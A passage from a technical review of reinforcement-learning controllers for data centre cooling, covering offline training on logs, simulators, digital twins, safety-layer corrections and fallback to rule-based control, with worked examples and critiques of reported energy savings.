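Deliberate exploration has its own drawbacks. During the month-long trial in the Indiana house, the occupants complained of discomfort three times under the learned controller, once while it was still adapting soon after it took over. Exploring safely also limits how much a controller can learn. Amria and colleagues found that longer records did not improve how well the large models captured the effects of the controls unless the deliberate changes were also big enough. The best results came from the largest changes, which an operator would be least willing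 to allow. Three hours of small steps were enough on Google's server floor, but the model was simple and conditions barely changed. A controller that explores only within a narrow range learns little about conditions outside it, so each time operators widen the range, they have to let the controller experiment again where its predictions are weakest.

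## Training on logged data and simulators before deployment

A controller can avoid experimenting on working servers by training before deployment, either on records of past operation or in a simulator. Operators have run policies trained each way in working data centres. But records do not show what happens under settings nobody tried, and a simulator never behaves exactly like the real cooling plant.

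### Unfamiliar actions in logged data

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed set of records. Many of its methods estimate the value of each action, meaning the total reward to expect if the controller takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. Training repeatedly moves each estimate towards a target:

$$Q(s,a)\ \leftarrow\ r + \gamma\,Q\bigl(s',\pi(s')\bigr)$$

Here *Q* is the estimated value, *r* is the recorded reward for action *a* in state *s*, *s′* is the state that followed, and *π(s′)* is the action the new policy would take there. The factor *γ*, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The records contain *r* and *s′*, but if the old controller never took an action like *π(s′)*, the value on the right is a guess, and training favours actions with high guesses.

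On a live plant, a controller that overrated an action would try it, get a worse result than predicted and lower its estimate. With only logs, nothing corrects the estimate, and the error spreads to the values of earlier actions. If the discount factor *γ* is 0.99 and the estimates gain one unit of false reward at every step, the total error approaches 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 units. In cooling, the overrated actions are likely to be ones that cool too little, because a careful controller's logs contain plenty of evidence that slower fans save power and almost none that they can overheat a server.

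Most offline methods keep the policy close to the recorded actions or lower the estimated value of unfamiliar ones. These restrictions can be too strict, since a policy that copied the old PID controllers exactly would be as safe as they were but would save no energy.

### A model of the server room with some physics built in

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried to loosen that restriction in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They worked in two server rooms that host a video-sharing website at a large commercial data centre in China. Their policy set the fan speed and valve opening of air handling units every five minutes.

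Zhan and colleagues had about 180,000 readings from 20 months in Room A and 140,000 from 15 months in Room B. Offline methods often use a million samples for much simpler test problems. The readings also had little variety, because PID loops had controlled the units as a group and staff had rarely changed the setpoints. Zhan and colleagues had no other data to train on, whereas Luo and colleagues had discarded their own records of rule-based control as uninformative.

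To get more from these records, they built assumptions about the room into the model. It represents the room as a graph, in which each air handling unit and each sensor is a point. Lines connect sensors that are close together, and connect each unit to the sensors it affects. The neural network combines information along these lines, so it does not have to learn from the records alone that a unit at one end of the room barely affects a rack at the other.

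The network then compresses the readings and commands into shorter lists of numbers, *z_s* for the state and *z_a* for the action. One part of the model, *f*, predicts how the state will change over the next step. Another part, *g*, starts from the later state and predicts the same change in reverse. The two predictions should cancel out, and training penalises any mismatch:

$$\ell = \bigl\|\, f(z_s,z_a) + g\bigl(z_s+f(z_s,z_a),\,z_a\bigr) \bigr\|^2$$

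With a single temperature, the forward part might predict a rise from 24.0 to 24.6 °C, a change of +0.6. Starting from 24.6 °C, the reverse part should predict −0.6. If it predicts −0.2 instead, the mismatch is 0.4 and the penalty is 0.16.

The idea comes from time-reversal symmetry, the principle that the basic laws of physics keep the same form if time runs backwards. The penalty requires only that the two parts of the model describe the same change consistently, so it can be used even though heat in a server room does not flow backwards.

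This check needs no recorded outcome, so the researchers could apply it to actions that never appear in the logs. A large mismatch suggests that the model's predictions are unreliable for that action. A small mismatch is weaker evidence that they are reliable, because a model whose predictions didn't depend on the valve at all could give +0.6 forwards and −0.6 backwards at every valve setting and still pass.

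In tests on the Room B records, both the graph structure and the symmetry penalty reduced prediction errors. The graph helped most with predictions several steps ahead.

### Keeping the policy near the records

The policy maximises the following score, averaged over the records:

$$\lambda\,Q\bigl(s,\pi(s)\bigr) - \bigl(\pi(s)-a\bigr)^2 - \ell\bigl(s,\pi(s)\bigr)$$

The value *Q* rewards actions that should save energy and keep the room cool. The squared term penalises any difference between the policy's action and the recorded one, *a*. The last term is the symmetry penalty for the policy's action.

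The factor *λ* scales the values so that their average size equals *α*, which Zhan and colleagues tuned between 2.5 and 10. They express commands as fractions of their full range, so moving one fan by 20 percentage points adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the squared term. Without the symmetry penalty, the move is worthwhile if it raises the predicted value by more than 1.6% of the average at an *α* of 2.5, or 0.4% at an *α* of 10. Raising *α* increased the savings up to a point. A large enough overestimate of a distant action's value would still outweigh the penalties.

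Temperature also enters only as a penalty. The reward subtracts the cube of each fan's speed, each valve's opening, and a term for every cold-aisle sensor:

$$\ln\bigl(1+e^{\,T-T_{\text{limit}}}\bigr)$$

The temperature penalty is about 0.05 when a sensor reads 3 °C below the limit, 0.69 at the limit and 2.13 at 2 °C above it. A similar term covers the air leaving each unit. The researchers divided each part of the reward by its average in the records, which makes the temperature penalty steep if the room has always been cold. If every sensor normally read 3 °C below the limit, the penalty for readings at the limit would be about 14 times its usual value.

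They also tried multiplying the reward's weight on cold-aisle temperature by 5 and by 10 on a small testbed with 22 servers. Energy use changed little and in no consistent direction, and the cold aisle stayed below its temperature limit in every run. They take this as a sign that the reward is robust. It could also mean that the policy's behaviour depended mostly on the logged data rather than the reward.

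Before deploying any policy, the team evaluated it on recorded data and inspected the commands it would have sent. In operation, the software averaged each command with the previous four, which made control smoother but slower. If the policy raised its fan speed command from 60% to 80%, the fan would go to 64% at once and reach 80% only after 20 minutes, which is too slow for a serious cooling failure. The software sent its commands directly to the air handling units, and Zhan and colleagues do not describe any automatic return to PID control.

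### Two thousand hours in a working data centre

The experiments ran for more than 2,000 hours in total between January and December 2024. The operator at first let the policy control only four units in each room, while PID loops ran the rest. It later allowed six, then all of them. The table shows the air handling units' energy use as a percentage of the servers' energy use.

| Units under the learned policy | Room A | Room B |
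|---|---|---|
| None (PID, two days in May) | 4.42 and 4.32 | 6.03 and 6.04 |
| 4 (three days in May) | 3.62 to 3.68 | 5.16 to 5.19 |
| 6 (six days in September) | 3.63 | 5.06 |
| All, 11 in Room A and 10 in Room B | 3.40 (24 hours in November) | 4.85 (55 hours, October to November) |

The reported savings of 14% to 21% come from these figures. Zhan and colleagues describe the savings as being in the data centre's cooling system, but they cover only the air handling units, not the chillers, pumps and cooling towers. If that other equipment used 16 units of energy for every 100 the servers used, the 21% saving in Room A would be about 4.5% of all cooling energy.

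The baseline was the units' default PID control, which left some fans at almost constant speed for long periods, even when the server load changed sharply. Better-tuned PID loops might have left less energy to save. The baseline figures also come from only about 14 daytime hours in May, while the runs with six or more units took place in autumn. Two other comparisons make the savings more credible. Energy use fell clearly when the policy took over all the units in each room, while server load and incoming water temperature stayed steady. In Room B, four units ran under the policy for 14 days in June and under PID control for 14 days in July, and they used less energy under the policy at every level of server load.

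The policy saved energy by running the fans more slowly and opening the water valves slightly further, which could simply move work to the chiller plant. The researchers found no noticeable change in the speed of the chilled-water pumps or the temperature of the incoming water, but they did not report the chillers' power. The savings do not seem to come from warmer air, since the cold aisles were slightly cooler under the learned policy in a comparison of two-day periods about six weeks apart.

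Zhan and colleagues observed no violation of the 25 °C limit on cold-aisle temperature in 2,000 hours of testing. This is the best published evidence that a policy trained only on logs can run server cooling safely, though it cannot rule out rare failures. If violations occurred at random about once every four weeks, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in that time. The PID loops also kept the cold aisles below 25 °C in the 14-day comparison, so the policy could only match them on this measure. During much of the testing, PID loops still controlled most of the room and could have compensated for a mistake by the policy.

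Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one commercial facility, and that penalties in the reward may not guarantee safety in unusual conditions. Results on the testbed support that caution. Conservative Q-learning, a standard offline method that gives unfamiliar actions low values, saved energy there but performed poorly at keeping to a 22 °C limit. The new method never exceeded the limit in six-hour runs at three levels of server load.

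### Simulators and the gap between model and plant

A simulator makes a policy's early mistakes harmless. It can also be used to train the policy for heatwaves that do not appear in the logs, or for a building too new to have logs.

But the policy learns how the simulator behaves, including its errors. Suppose the simulator assumes clean air filters, and the policy learns that a fan speed of 70% supplies all the air the servers draw. If dirty filters cut the real flow to 80% of that amount, the inlet air in the small hall from the earlier airflow example would settle at 26.6 °C instead of 24 °C. A policy that reads the temperature might respond, but its training never included this combination of readings. As with a learned model, searching for savings also favours settings that appear to save energy only because the simulator is wrong.

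Early work on reinforcement learning for data centre cooling relied heavily on simulation. In 2017, Yuanlong Li, Yonggang Wen and colleagues reported savings of up to 15%, using a simulator and recorded data from Singapore's National Supercomputing Centre. In 2018, IBM researchers released a testbed that connected learning algorithms to EnergyPlus, a building simulator. Their policy did 22% better than a controller built into EnergyPlus. Neither figure is a saving at a working plant, and IBM's also depends on how good the built-in controller was.

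The Singapore method later ran on real equipment at the small testbed in China. Zhan and colleagues had no reliable simulator of the testbed, so they trained the method on logs. It used little energy but often let the cold aisle get too warm. The method was not designed to be trained on logs, so the result is stronger evidence about the danger of unfamiliar actions than about simulators.

### Meta's simulator-trained policy

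Zhan and colleagues argue that simulator-trained policies are hard to deploy because simulators unavoidably differ from real server rooms. Meta had already deployed such a policy, which, according to a 2024 Meta engineering post, has directly controlled airflow at one of the company's data centre regions since 2021.

Most of Meta's data centres cool their servers with outdoor air instead of chillers. Fans push the air through filters and a misting chamber, which cools or humidifies it when necessary, and then down to the servers. Separate loops control the air's temperature, humidity and flow. The learned policy changes only the airflow setpoint, which the building's software previously calculated from a few inputs such as server load, cold-aisle temperature and air pressure.

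Meta's simulator uses the building's geometry, construction materials, cooling equipment and control strategies. Given the weather, server load and setpoints, it calculates energy use, cold-aisle temperature and the pressure between aisles. Training starts from a recorded state of the building. The program tries different airflow setpoints, the simulator predicts the next state and reward for each, and the program keeps those with the best rewards. A neural network then learns to make similar choices.

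Meta says it chose this approach because a policy learning online could breach service requirements or make temperatures unsafe. The simulator also lets Meta train the policy for conditions the building has not yet experienced and introduce it quickly at new sites.

On average, the pilot cut supply fan energy by 20% and water use by 4%. Because fan power rises with roughly the cube of speed, reducing airflow by only about 7% saves 20% of the energy. If the old software supplied more air than the servers drew, the policy could remove some of the excess without making hot exhaust flow back to the racks. Meta reports that temperatures stayed within specification, though its operating range extends to 30 °C, above ASHRAE's recommended maximum of 27 °C.

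This is important evidence because the pilot lasted for years, but Meta does not explain how it calculated the 20% or publish a confidence interval. One graph compares the policy's airflow with what the old software would have requested at the same time, and Meta notes that airflow savings convert easily into energy savings. The 20% may therefore have been estimated from airflow rather than measured with energy meters. It also covers only the supply fans.

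The simulator's errors were probably less dangerous because Meta's policy had only one main setting to choose, and the ordinary loops still controlled temperature and humidity. Zhan's policy had to coordinate up to 22 commands in a room where the units affect one another. By the time of the post, Meta was extending its policy to its other existing data centres and planned to use the same method when designing new ones for AI.

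### Testing actions in a digital twin

A digital twin is a model of a particular plant that receives sensor data from it and adjusts to match. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, propose using one both to train policies and to test their actions before the plant carries them out:

1. Sensor readings update the twin.
2. Several trained policies suggest actions for the current conditions.
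3. The twin predicts what each action would do, and the software moves unsafe ones to the nearest allowed setting.
4. The software selects the best action, and an engineer can approve, change or reject it.

Testing in the digital twin reveals a dangerous action only if the twin predicts the danger. Because the policies also train in the twin, an error in it could both lead a policy to learn a dangerous action and hide the danger during testing. An engineer might catch the mistake, but checking every action would bring back the work that led Google's operators to ask for automatic control.

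The researchers built an EnergyPlus model of a real data centre, calibrated it with historical records, and used it to compare learned policies with a standard rule-based controller. A policy that controlled only the air handling units saved 3.08% of cooling power, and one that also set the chilled-water temperature saved 4.09%. The second policy chose colder water, which increased the chillers' power but reduced the pumps' and fans' power by more. Both policies kept server inlet temperatures between 18 and 27 °C throughout.

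These savings come from the twin. Zhang and colleagues give no savings measured on the plant itself, although the paper's abstract describes a case study on a real cooling system. The twin's predictions of total cooling power differed from the historical data by an average of 1.86%, which is almost half the larger saving. Some of that error would affect both controllers equally and cancel out. However, the better policy used colder water than the rules did, so the twin's accuracy under past settings does not guarantee its accuracy under the settings that produced the saving.

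### Generating a new policy when the data centre changes

A policy can also become outdated when an operator installs more servers or agrees a different temperature limit with a customer. *DCoPilot* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses generative AI to produce a replacement policy without new training.

A large language model (GPT-3.5 Turbo) writes several candidate reward functions. The system trains policies with each function under the highest and lowest server loads and temperature limits, and the language model uses the results to improve the functions. The system then trains policies for many combinations in between. A *hypernetwork*, a neural network that outputs the weights of another network, learns from the behaviour of these policies. It can then immediately produce a policy for a new load and temperature limit within the range it trained on.

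Li and colleagues tested DCoPilot in a 40-day simulation, with a new temperature limit on day 14 and more servers on day 28. Average violations under DCoPilot stayed below 0.1 °C. Under a competing method, violations reached about 4 °C while it retrained for ten days in the simulated data centre.

That comparison probably exaggerates the advantage. Operators usually know in advance when they will install servers, so they could train a new policy in the simulator beforehand. In the paper, training eight policies took about eight minutes on a machine with four graphics processors. A simpler alternative, ordinary PID code written by a language model, also did fairly well. Its temperature violations averaged 0.05 to 0.36 °C across five sets of tasks, compared with 0.01 to 0.19 °C for DCoPilot. In one of the two simulated server rooms, its energy efficiency was almost the same as DCoPilot's.

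All of DCoPilot's results come from simulation. Li and colleagues acknowledge that sensor noise, slow equipment and inaccurate airflow models could cause problems in a real plant. They also note that the method discourages violations during training but provides no worst-case guarantee. It cannot yet handle changes to the cooling system's layout, such as an additional chiller.

### How much of the evidence is simulated

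Most published research on these controllers has not reached a working plant. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* classified 28 studies of control methods by where the researchers tested them:

| Where the researchers tested the method | Studies |
|---|---|
| Simulation or replay of recorded data only | 18 |
| Physical testbed or field trial | 2 |
| Production facility | 3 |
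| Analysis or measurement without a running controller | 5 |

Simulation-only studies make up 64% of the total (95% interval: 46% to 82%). The exact share is uncertain because the sample includes methods for scheduling computing work as well as cooling, and one person classified the studies from their abstracts. The production work that the survey cites includes a network that predicted PUE and a system that delays computing until cleaner electricity is available. Neither controls cooling, so learned cooling control has even less field evidence than the table suggests.

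Kahil, Sharma and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view in *Reinforcement learning for data center energy efficiency optimization*, a review of 65 studies of cooling and computing. They name the lack of real-time validation as a major gap, along with the lack of standard measures for reporting savings. Without such measures, readers cannot rank Meta's saving of 20% for supply fans, Zhan's 14% to 21% for air handling units and DCVerse's 4.09% for a whole simulated cooling system.

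Surveys of published papers probably undercount deployments, because companies often keep their results private. Meta, for example, ran its policy for about three years before publishing these savings. But unpublished deployments do not help an outside operator judge the risk, and companies have more reason to publicise a successful pilot than one they had to switch off.

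## Correcting unsafe actions with a model of temperature

Training on logs or in a simulator makes dangerous actions less likely, but it cannot block one that the policy still chooses. Operators can add a check that runs every time the policy acts. The check uses a thermal model to predict temperature from the commands and the server load, and it changes any command predicted to overheat the room. Researchers call such checks projection, shielding or safety layers. They correct the one action that the policy has already chosen, whereas BCOOLER's filter removed unsafe candidates before the controller chose among the rest.

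### Finding the nearest safe action

1. The policy proposes an action, such as a supply air temperature and an airflow.
2. The thermal model predicts the temperature that the action would produce.
3. If the prediction is below the limit by at least a set margin, the system applies the action unchanged.
4. Otherwise, the system searches for the closest action that passes the check, and applies that one.

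Step 4 is a constrained optimisation:

$$a_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_{a'}\ \|a'-a\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat T(s,a') + m \le T_{\max}$$

Here *a* is the proposed action, *a′* is any action the equipment can carry out, *T̂* is the predicted temperature in state *s*, and *m* is the margin for error. Staying close to *a* keeps as much as possible of what the policy has learned about saving energy. Other methods, such as Yang and colleagues', move the action towards what the rule-based controller would do.

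Take the small hall from the earlier examples, with servers producing 100 kW, and assume that its air mixes completely. Once the temperature settles, the air that has passed through the servers is at

$$\hat T = T_{\text{supply}} + \frac{P}{\rho\,c_p\,V}$$

Suppose this air must not exceed 32 °C and the margin is 1 °C, so the prediction must be 31 °C or lower. The policy proposes supplying 7 cubic metres of air per second at 22 °C. The model predicts 33.8 °C, so the action fails the check. The table shows three ways to correct it, treating a change of 1 °C as equal in size to a change of 1 cubic metre per second.

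| Action | Supply air | Airflow | Predicted temperature | Distance from proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 22.0 °C | 7.0 m³/s | 33.8 °C | 0 |
| Colder air only | 19.2 °C | 7.0 m³/s | 31.0 °C | 2.8 |
| More air only | 22.0 °C | 9.2 m³/s | 31.0 °C | 2.2 |
| Nearest safe action | 21.0 °C | 8.3 m³/s | 31.0 °C | 1.6 |

The system applies the last one. If the model's prediction is 0.8 °C too low, the hall reaches 31.8 °C, which is still within the limit because of the margin. But if the server load rises by 15% just after the decision, the hall reaches 32.5 °C and exceeds the limit.

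The nearest safe action may not use the least energy. In this case it raises ideal fan power by about 64%, and colder air alone might have used less energy. Which safe action is nearest also depends on how the engineer weighs a one-degree change in air temperature against a change in airflow of one cubic metre per second.

### Penalties compared with hard limits

A penalty in the reward lowers the policy's score after the room overheats, so the policy usually has to overheat a real or simulated room before it learns not to. Even after training, the penalty doesn't block any commands.

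The size of the penalty is also hard to choose. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Tropical Air Free-Cooled Data Center Control* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes a testbed that cools servers with outdoor air in a hot, humid climate. Damp air and pollutants together corrode hardware, so the controller mixes in hot exhaust air to lower the relative humidity. It has to keep both temperature and humidity below their limits. With fixed penalties, the policy could minimise only energy use or only violations of the limits, and each new pair of limits needed new penalties.

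Le and colleagues' alternative adjusts the penalty during training, using a method called Lagrangian relaxation. In its simplest form, the weight *λ* on violations changes as follows:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(c-d)\bigr)$$

Here *c* is the recent average violation, *d* is the average allowed and *η* sets the speed of adjustment. If *λ* is 10, *η* is 2, and violations average 1.5 °C when only 0.5 °C is allowed, the weight rises to 12. It keeps rising while the average violation is above the allowed level. This version saved more cooling energy than fixed penalties and broke the limits less often. Le and colleagues trained and tested it on models built from the testbed's data, without giving it control of the testbed.

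An adjustable penalty still limits only an average, so it can permit rare, severe overheating. In *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, Su, Wu and colleagues (2024) class both kinds of penalty as methods that encourage a policy to respect limits but don't guarantee that it will. They class projection, shielding and safety layers as methods for hard limits. But they warn that a guarantee that holds in theory may fail on real equipment, because the model differs from the system it describes.

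### Physics-guided correction in simulated data centres

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022) give the most detailed comparison of penalties and corrections for server cooling in *Green Data Center Cooling Control via Physics-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their policy set the temperature and flow of the supply air every 15 minutes in a simulated data centre with a 32 °C limit. They first trained it with only a penalty. In some runs, it broke the limit more than 1,000 times in 50 days, or 4,800 decisions. It sometimes exceeded the limit by more than 15 °C, even when its target temperature was 21 °C.

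They then added a correction, which needed a thermal model accurate in conditions the old controller had avoided. A neural network predicted temperatures in those conditions with an average error below 0.5 °C after training on random exploration that included overheating, but did badly when trained only on ordinary records.

A physical equation avoided much of this problem. It already includes the effects of supply temperature and airflow, so only one unknown constant has to be estimated from the records. The best version, fitted to ordinary, safe records, had an average error below 0.9 °C, even in tests that included unsafe temperatures.

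Wang and colleagues compared five kinds of protection in a data centre cooled by chilled water. Each policy began by imitating the conventional controller and then learned for 50 days. The larger counts below are estimates from the ratios they report.

| Protection | Violations in 50 days | A quarter of violations exceeded the limit by more than |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward | about 500 | 14.5 °C |
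| Maximum cooling after each violation | about 360 | 7.6 °C |
| Correction with a linear model | about 500 | 2.3 °C |
| Correction with a physical model that assumes temperatures have settled | about 450 | 1.5 °C |
| Correction with a physical model of changing temperatures | 5 | 0.8 °C |

The best correction reduced the violation rate from about 10% of decisions to about 0.1%. Switching to maximum cooling after a violation was much less effective, because a violation has to occur before each switch.

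In this test the server load stayed constant between decisions. The team also used a load recorded at a data centre with 4,000 servers, and this load changed every minute. To prepare for sudden increases, one version of the correction predicted the load using the steepest rise from the same starting level in four days of records.

| Protection | Total power | Violations | Median violation |
|---|---|---|---|
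| Penalty in the reward | 79.5 kW | 3,446 | 4.5 °C |
| Correction that assumes a constant load | 81.3 kW | 42 | 0.7 °C |
| Correction that assumes the steepest recorded rise | 82.2 kW | 18 | 0.3 °C |

The most cautious version used about 3% more power than the penalty-based method and had over 99% fewer violations. Almost any operator would benefit from that trade, but the test load repeated only two further days from the same records, so it contained few surprises.

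The savings over conventional control are much less convincing. In the chilled-water test, the best correction cut the whole data centre's power use, including the servers, by 26.4% from the baseline in Singapore's climate and 22.7% in Chicago's. The baseline was the built-in controller of the simulator EnergyPlus, and this controller held its target by adjusting only the supply air temperature.

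Much of the saving came from the servers. In the earlier test with only a penalty, the policy supplied colder air, which slowed the servers' internal fans and cut the servers' power by more than 20%. A saving that large depends heavily on how the simulator models those fans. A better baseline would also have adjusted the airflow.

### Biased models and equipment faults

Correcting actions with a biased model can lead to more temperature violations than using a penalty. When Wang and colleagues repeated their comparison in a data centre that cools its air directly with refrigerant, the correction that assumed temperatures had settled led to about 1.4 times as many violations as the penalty. The correction's violations were much smaller, however, with a quarter of them exceeding the limit by more than 2.4 °C, compared with 9.1 °C for the penalty.

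A likely reason is that a correction moves the action only as far as the predicted limit. If the model predicts temperatures slightly too low, each correction produces a small violation. Wang and colleagues' formula has no separate error margin. A margin of about 2.4 °C might have prevented most of these violations, but cooling would have used more energy.

The chilled-water results may also overstate how well the physical model would work in a real building. EnergyPlus and the correction both assume that the air in a hall is fully mixed, and they use the same basic equation for its temperature. The test therefore could not show what happens when that assumption is wrong, although it could show the effects of slow cooling equipment and changing loads.

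Equipment faults also cause errors, because the correction relies on the plant delivering the requested temperature and airflow. In the worked example, if a fan fault reduced the real airflow from 8.3 to 6 cubic metres per second, the model would still predict 31.0 °C, but the hall would settle at 34.8 °C. Using measured airflow would reveal this fault if the sensor worked. Wang and colleagues did not test failed fans or faulty sensors.

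A model can also become biased as the data centre changes. *Phyllis* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up from the same research group, aims to adapt a learned policy quickly to these changes while keeping temperatures safe.

### Hot spots hidden by an average

A model with a single temperature for the whole hall cannot detect a hot spot. If nine racks receive air at 24 °C and a tenth receives it at 35 °C, the average is 25.1 °C. The action would pass a check on that average even though the tenth rack was above the 32 °C limit for class A1 hardware. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports that most studies of learned cooling either work at building level or treat the data centre as one thermal zone.

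Engineers can calculate the temperature at every point in a hall with computational fluid dynamics, which simulates the flow of air and heat in detail. This takes too long to repeat for every possible correction. Wang and colleagues therefore ran 96 such simulations in advance and extracted five typical temperature patterns from them. Their faster model adds these patterns together:

$$T(x) = T_0(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{5} \beta_i\,\phi_i(x)$$

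Here *T₀* is the average temperature at point *x*, and each *φ* is a temperature pattern, such as one end of a row being warmer than the other. The weights *β* depend on the cooling commands and the server load. The correction can then check many locations separately. On 36 further simulations, two versions of the model had average errors of 0.54 °C and 0.46 °C.

The team tested both versions in a simulated hall with 299 servers and one cooling unit. The limit on warming between the cold and hot aisles was 20 °C. The more accurate version stayed almost entirely within this limit during a month of training. The other exceeded it a few times, mostly by less than 1 °C. Both saved about 14% of total power compared with a PID controller. A learned controller with no protection saved about 15% but often exceeded the limit.

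Part of that saving may come from running closer to the limit. The PID controller aimed for an air temperature rise of 18 °C, 2 °C below the maximum. Letting the air warm by 20 °C requires 10% less airflow, which cuts ideal fan power by 27%. The limit applies only to the rise, so supply air that was too warm from the start would not breach it.

This is still a useful test of hot spots, because the air in the simulated hall was not uniform. But the team derived the five patterns from the same type of simulation that they used for the test. If staff moved a rack or a panel blocked a vent, the real hall might develop a hot spot that no combination of those patterns could describe.

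### When no safe action remains

Sometimes no action passes the check. Suppose the cooling equipment in the small hall can supply air no colder than 18 °C, and a failed fan has cut its maximum airflow to 5 cubic metres per second. The model predicts 34.6 °C even at full cooling. The optimisation then has no solution, so the designers must decide in advance what the system should do in this case.

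As with BCOOLER, handing control to the rules would not provide more cooling. Relaxing the limit would let the software choose an action, but the servers would still be hot. It would be better to run the remaining equipment at full power and move some computing work elsewhere. In this example, reducing the servers' power from 100 to 78 kW would lower the predicted temperature to 31 °C.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee zero violations, partly because the server load is unpredictable. As a last defence, they suggest a standby cooling unit with a duct that sends cold air straight to the hot zone when temperatures approach the limit. Sensors would check the temperatures about once a second. They did not test the idea.

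A policy can also create such a state itself, as in the earlier example of a chiller that could not restart for two hours. A correction that looks only 15 minutes ahead would have let the policy turn that chiller off.

A controller can act earlier by using a *Lyapunov function*, a number calculated from the system's state that is zero in the desired condition and positive elsewhere. If no action increases this number, the system cannot drift further from that condition. For the small hall, the function could be the square of the number of degrees above 25 °C, which is 16 at 29 °C. An action that would bring the hall to 28.5 °C lowers the value to 12.25 and is allowed. An action that would let the hall reach 30 °C raises it to 25 and is rejected, although the hall would still be 2 °C below its limit.

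In *Toward Model-Assisted Safe Reinforcement Learning for Data Center Cooling Control*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied a Lyapunov-based method to data centres and addressed hot spots. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, they replaced the assumption of a uniform temperature with a measure of whether individual racks stay within their limits.

A controller that uses a Lyapunov function still needs an accurate model, because it has to predict how each action will change the function's value. Preventing that value from increasing can also be impossible. If the server load doubles, the temperature may rise for a while under every available action. A practical version therefore has to allow some increase, and the designer has to decide how much is safe.

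### Other methods and the evidence outside simulation

*SafeCool* (Wan, Duan and colleagues, 2023) combines a model that predicts the plant's next state with another that estimates the risk of each action. The controller plans ahead with model-predictive control and uses the risk estimates to guide exploration. Wan and colleagues report that the models also let the controller learn from less data.

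In *Residual Physics and Post-Posed Shielding for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Method*, Zhang, Mahbod and colleagues (2024) sought to keep temperatures safe and reduce the data needed to learn to control computer room air conditioners. In a typical residual-physics model, an equation makes the basic prediction and a neural network learns only the remaining error. If the equation predicts 31.0 °C and the network has learned that the hall runs 0.7 °C warmer at high load, the combined prediction at high load is 31.7 °C. Post-posed shielding checks an action after the policy has chosen it.

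Qingang Zhang, who led that study, also led work on DRL-S, a method published in 2023 that aimed to make learning on real data centre equipment safe. Zhang's more recent DCVerse project includes the same kind of correction in its digital twin. In the DCVerse paper, Zhang and colleagues note that correcting actions can reduce the policy's performance, because the plant carries out a different action from the one the policy chose. They prefer to test several policies in the twin beforehand and choose the best one that stays within the limits, which should leave fewer actions to correct.

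*A Safety-Aware Direct Control Optimization Method for Industrial Data Center Cooling Systems* (June 2026) goes further and builds the limits into the policy itself. The paper argues that adjusting the setpoints of PID controllers often makes cooling machines work against one another and waste energy. Its policy controls the equipment directly, which could avoid some of the conflict but may also remove local loops that would otherwise correct small mistakes.

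Evidence from physical equipment is scarce. All of Wang and colleagues' results come from simulation, as do DCVerse's savings. *TESLA* (2024), a related method, ran on a real data centre testbed. It predicts temperature and cooling energy, then searches for the best settings at every step. On average it used 10.1% less cooling energy than fixed settings and caused no thermal violations. However, it penalises cooling interruptions in the score it optimises, so the result is better evidence for using temperature predictions than for enforcing a hard limit. Fixed settings are also an easier baseline to beat than a well-tuned sequence of operations.

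## Ways to build a learned policy on an existing controller

Correcting a policy's actions requires a temperature model that stays accurate in unusual conditions. Many operators lack such a model, but most of them have a rule-based controller that has run the plant for years. Researchers use the term *control prior*, or sometimes policy prior, for an existing controller that guides or limits a learned policy.

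Designers use a control prior in five main ways. To compare them, suppose that on a mild afternoon the rules set the chilled water to 7 °C. A learned policy favours 11 °C, at which the plant has never run, because warmer water takes less energy to produce.

| Design | Setpoint the plant receives |
|---|---|
| Fallback | 11 °C, until the servers get too warm, then 7 °C |
| Imitation followed by improvement | About 7 °C at first, moving towards 11 °C over days or weeks |
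| Residual control, with corrections of up to 1.5 °C | 8.5 °C |
| Weighted mixing, with equal weights | 9 °C |
| Conservative exploration | 7 °C on most early days, 11 °C on a few |

### Fallback and the Simplex architecture

In a fallback design, the learned policy has full control until something goes wrong, and then the rule-based controller takes over. This design is generalised in the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha helped to develop. It combines a complex controller that nobody can prove safe, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a decision module that switches between them.

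Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses simpler control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions the secondary one can handle.

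That requirement is stricter than staying within the safety limits. In *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020) call a state *recoverable* if the backup controller can keep the system safe from that state onward. A server hall at 31 °C with a limit of 32 °C is still safe, but if it is warming quickly, it may no longer be recoverable.

Suppose the 11 °C water is too warm and the air entering the servers heats up by 0.5 °C a minute. If the rules take over, their colder water needs six minutes to take effect. The air warms by another 3 °C in that time, so control must return to the rules at 29 °C or below. If the decision module checks the temperature only every five minutes, the air could pass 29 °C just after a check and warm by 2.5 °C before the next one. In general, the module has to switch at

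$$T_{\text{switch}} = T_{\max} - r\,(t_{\text{check}} + t_{\text{recover}})$$

where *r* is the fastest rate of warming. Here that is 32 − 0.5 × (5 + 6) = 26.5 °C, or 5.5 °C below the limit. The threshold is also below ASHRAE's recommended maximum of 27 °C, so the policy could never use the top of the normal operating range. Checking every 30 seconds would raise the threshold to 28.75 °C.

A faster backup would also help. Mehmood and colleagues design theirs only to move the system towards safer states as quickly as possible, so that the complex controller can run more of the time. A cooling plant could fall back on maximum cooling instead of its usual energy-saving rules. If maximum cooling took effect in three minutes, the five-minute check could use a threshold of 28 °C.

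No threshold of this kind protects against a complete loss of cooling. Without cooling, the small hall with 8 tonnes of metal would warm by at least 1.4 °C a minute. At that rate, the formula gives a threshold below 17 °C, which is colder than the hall normally runs.

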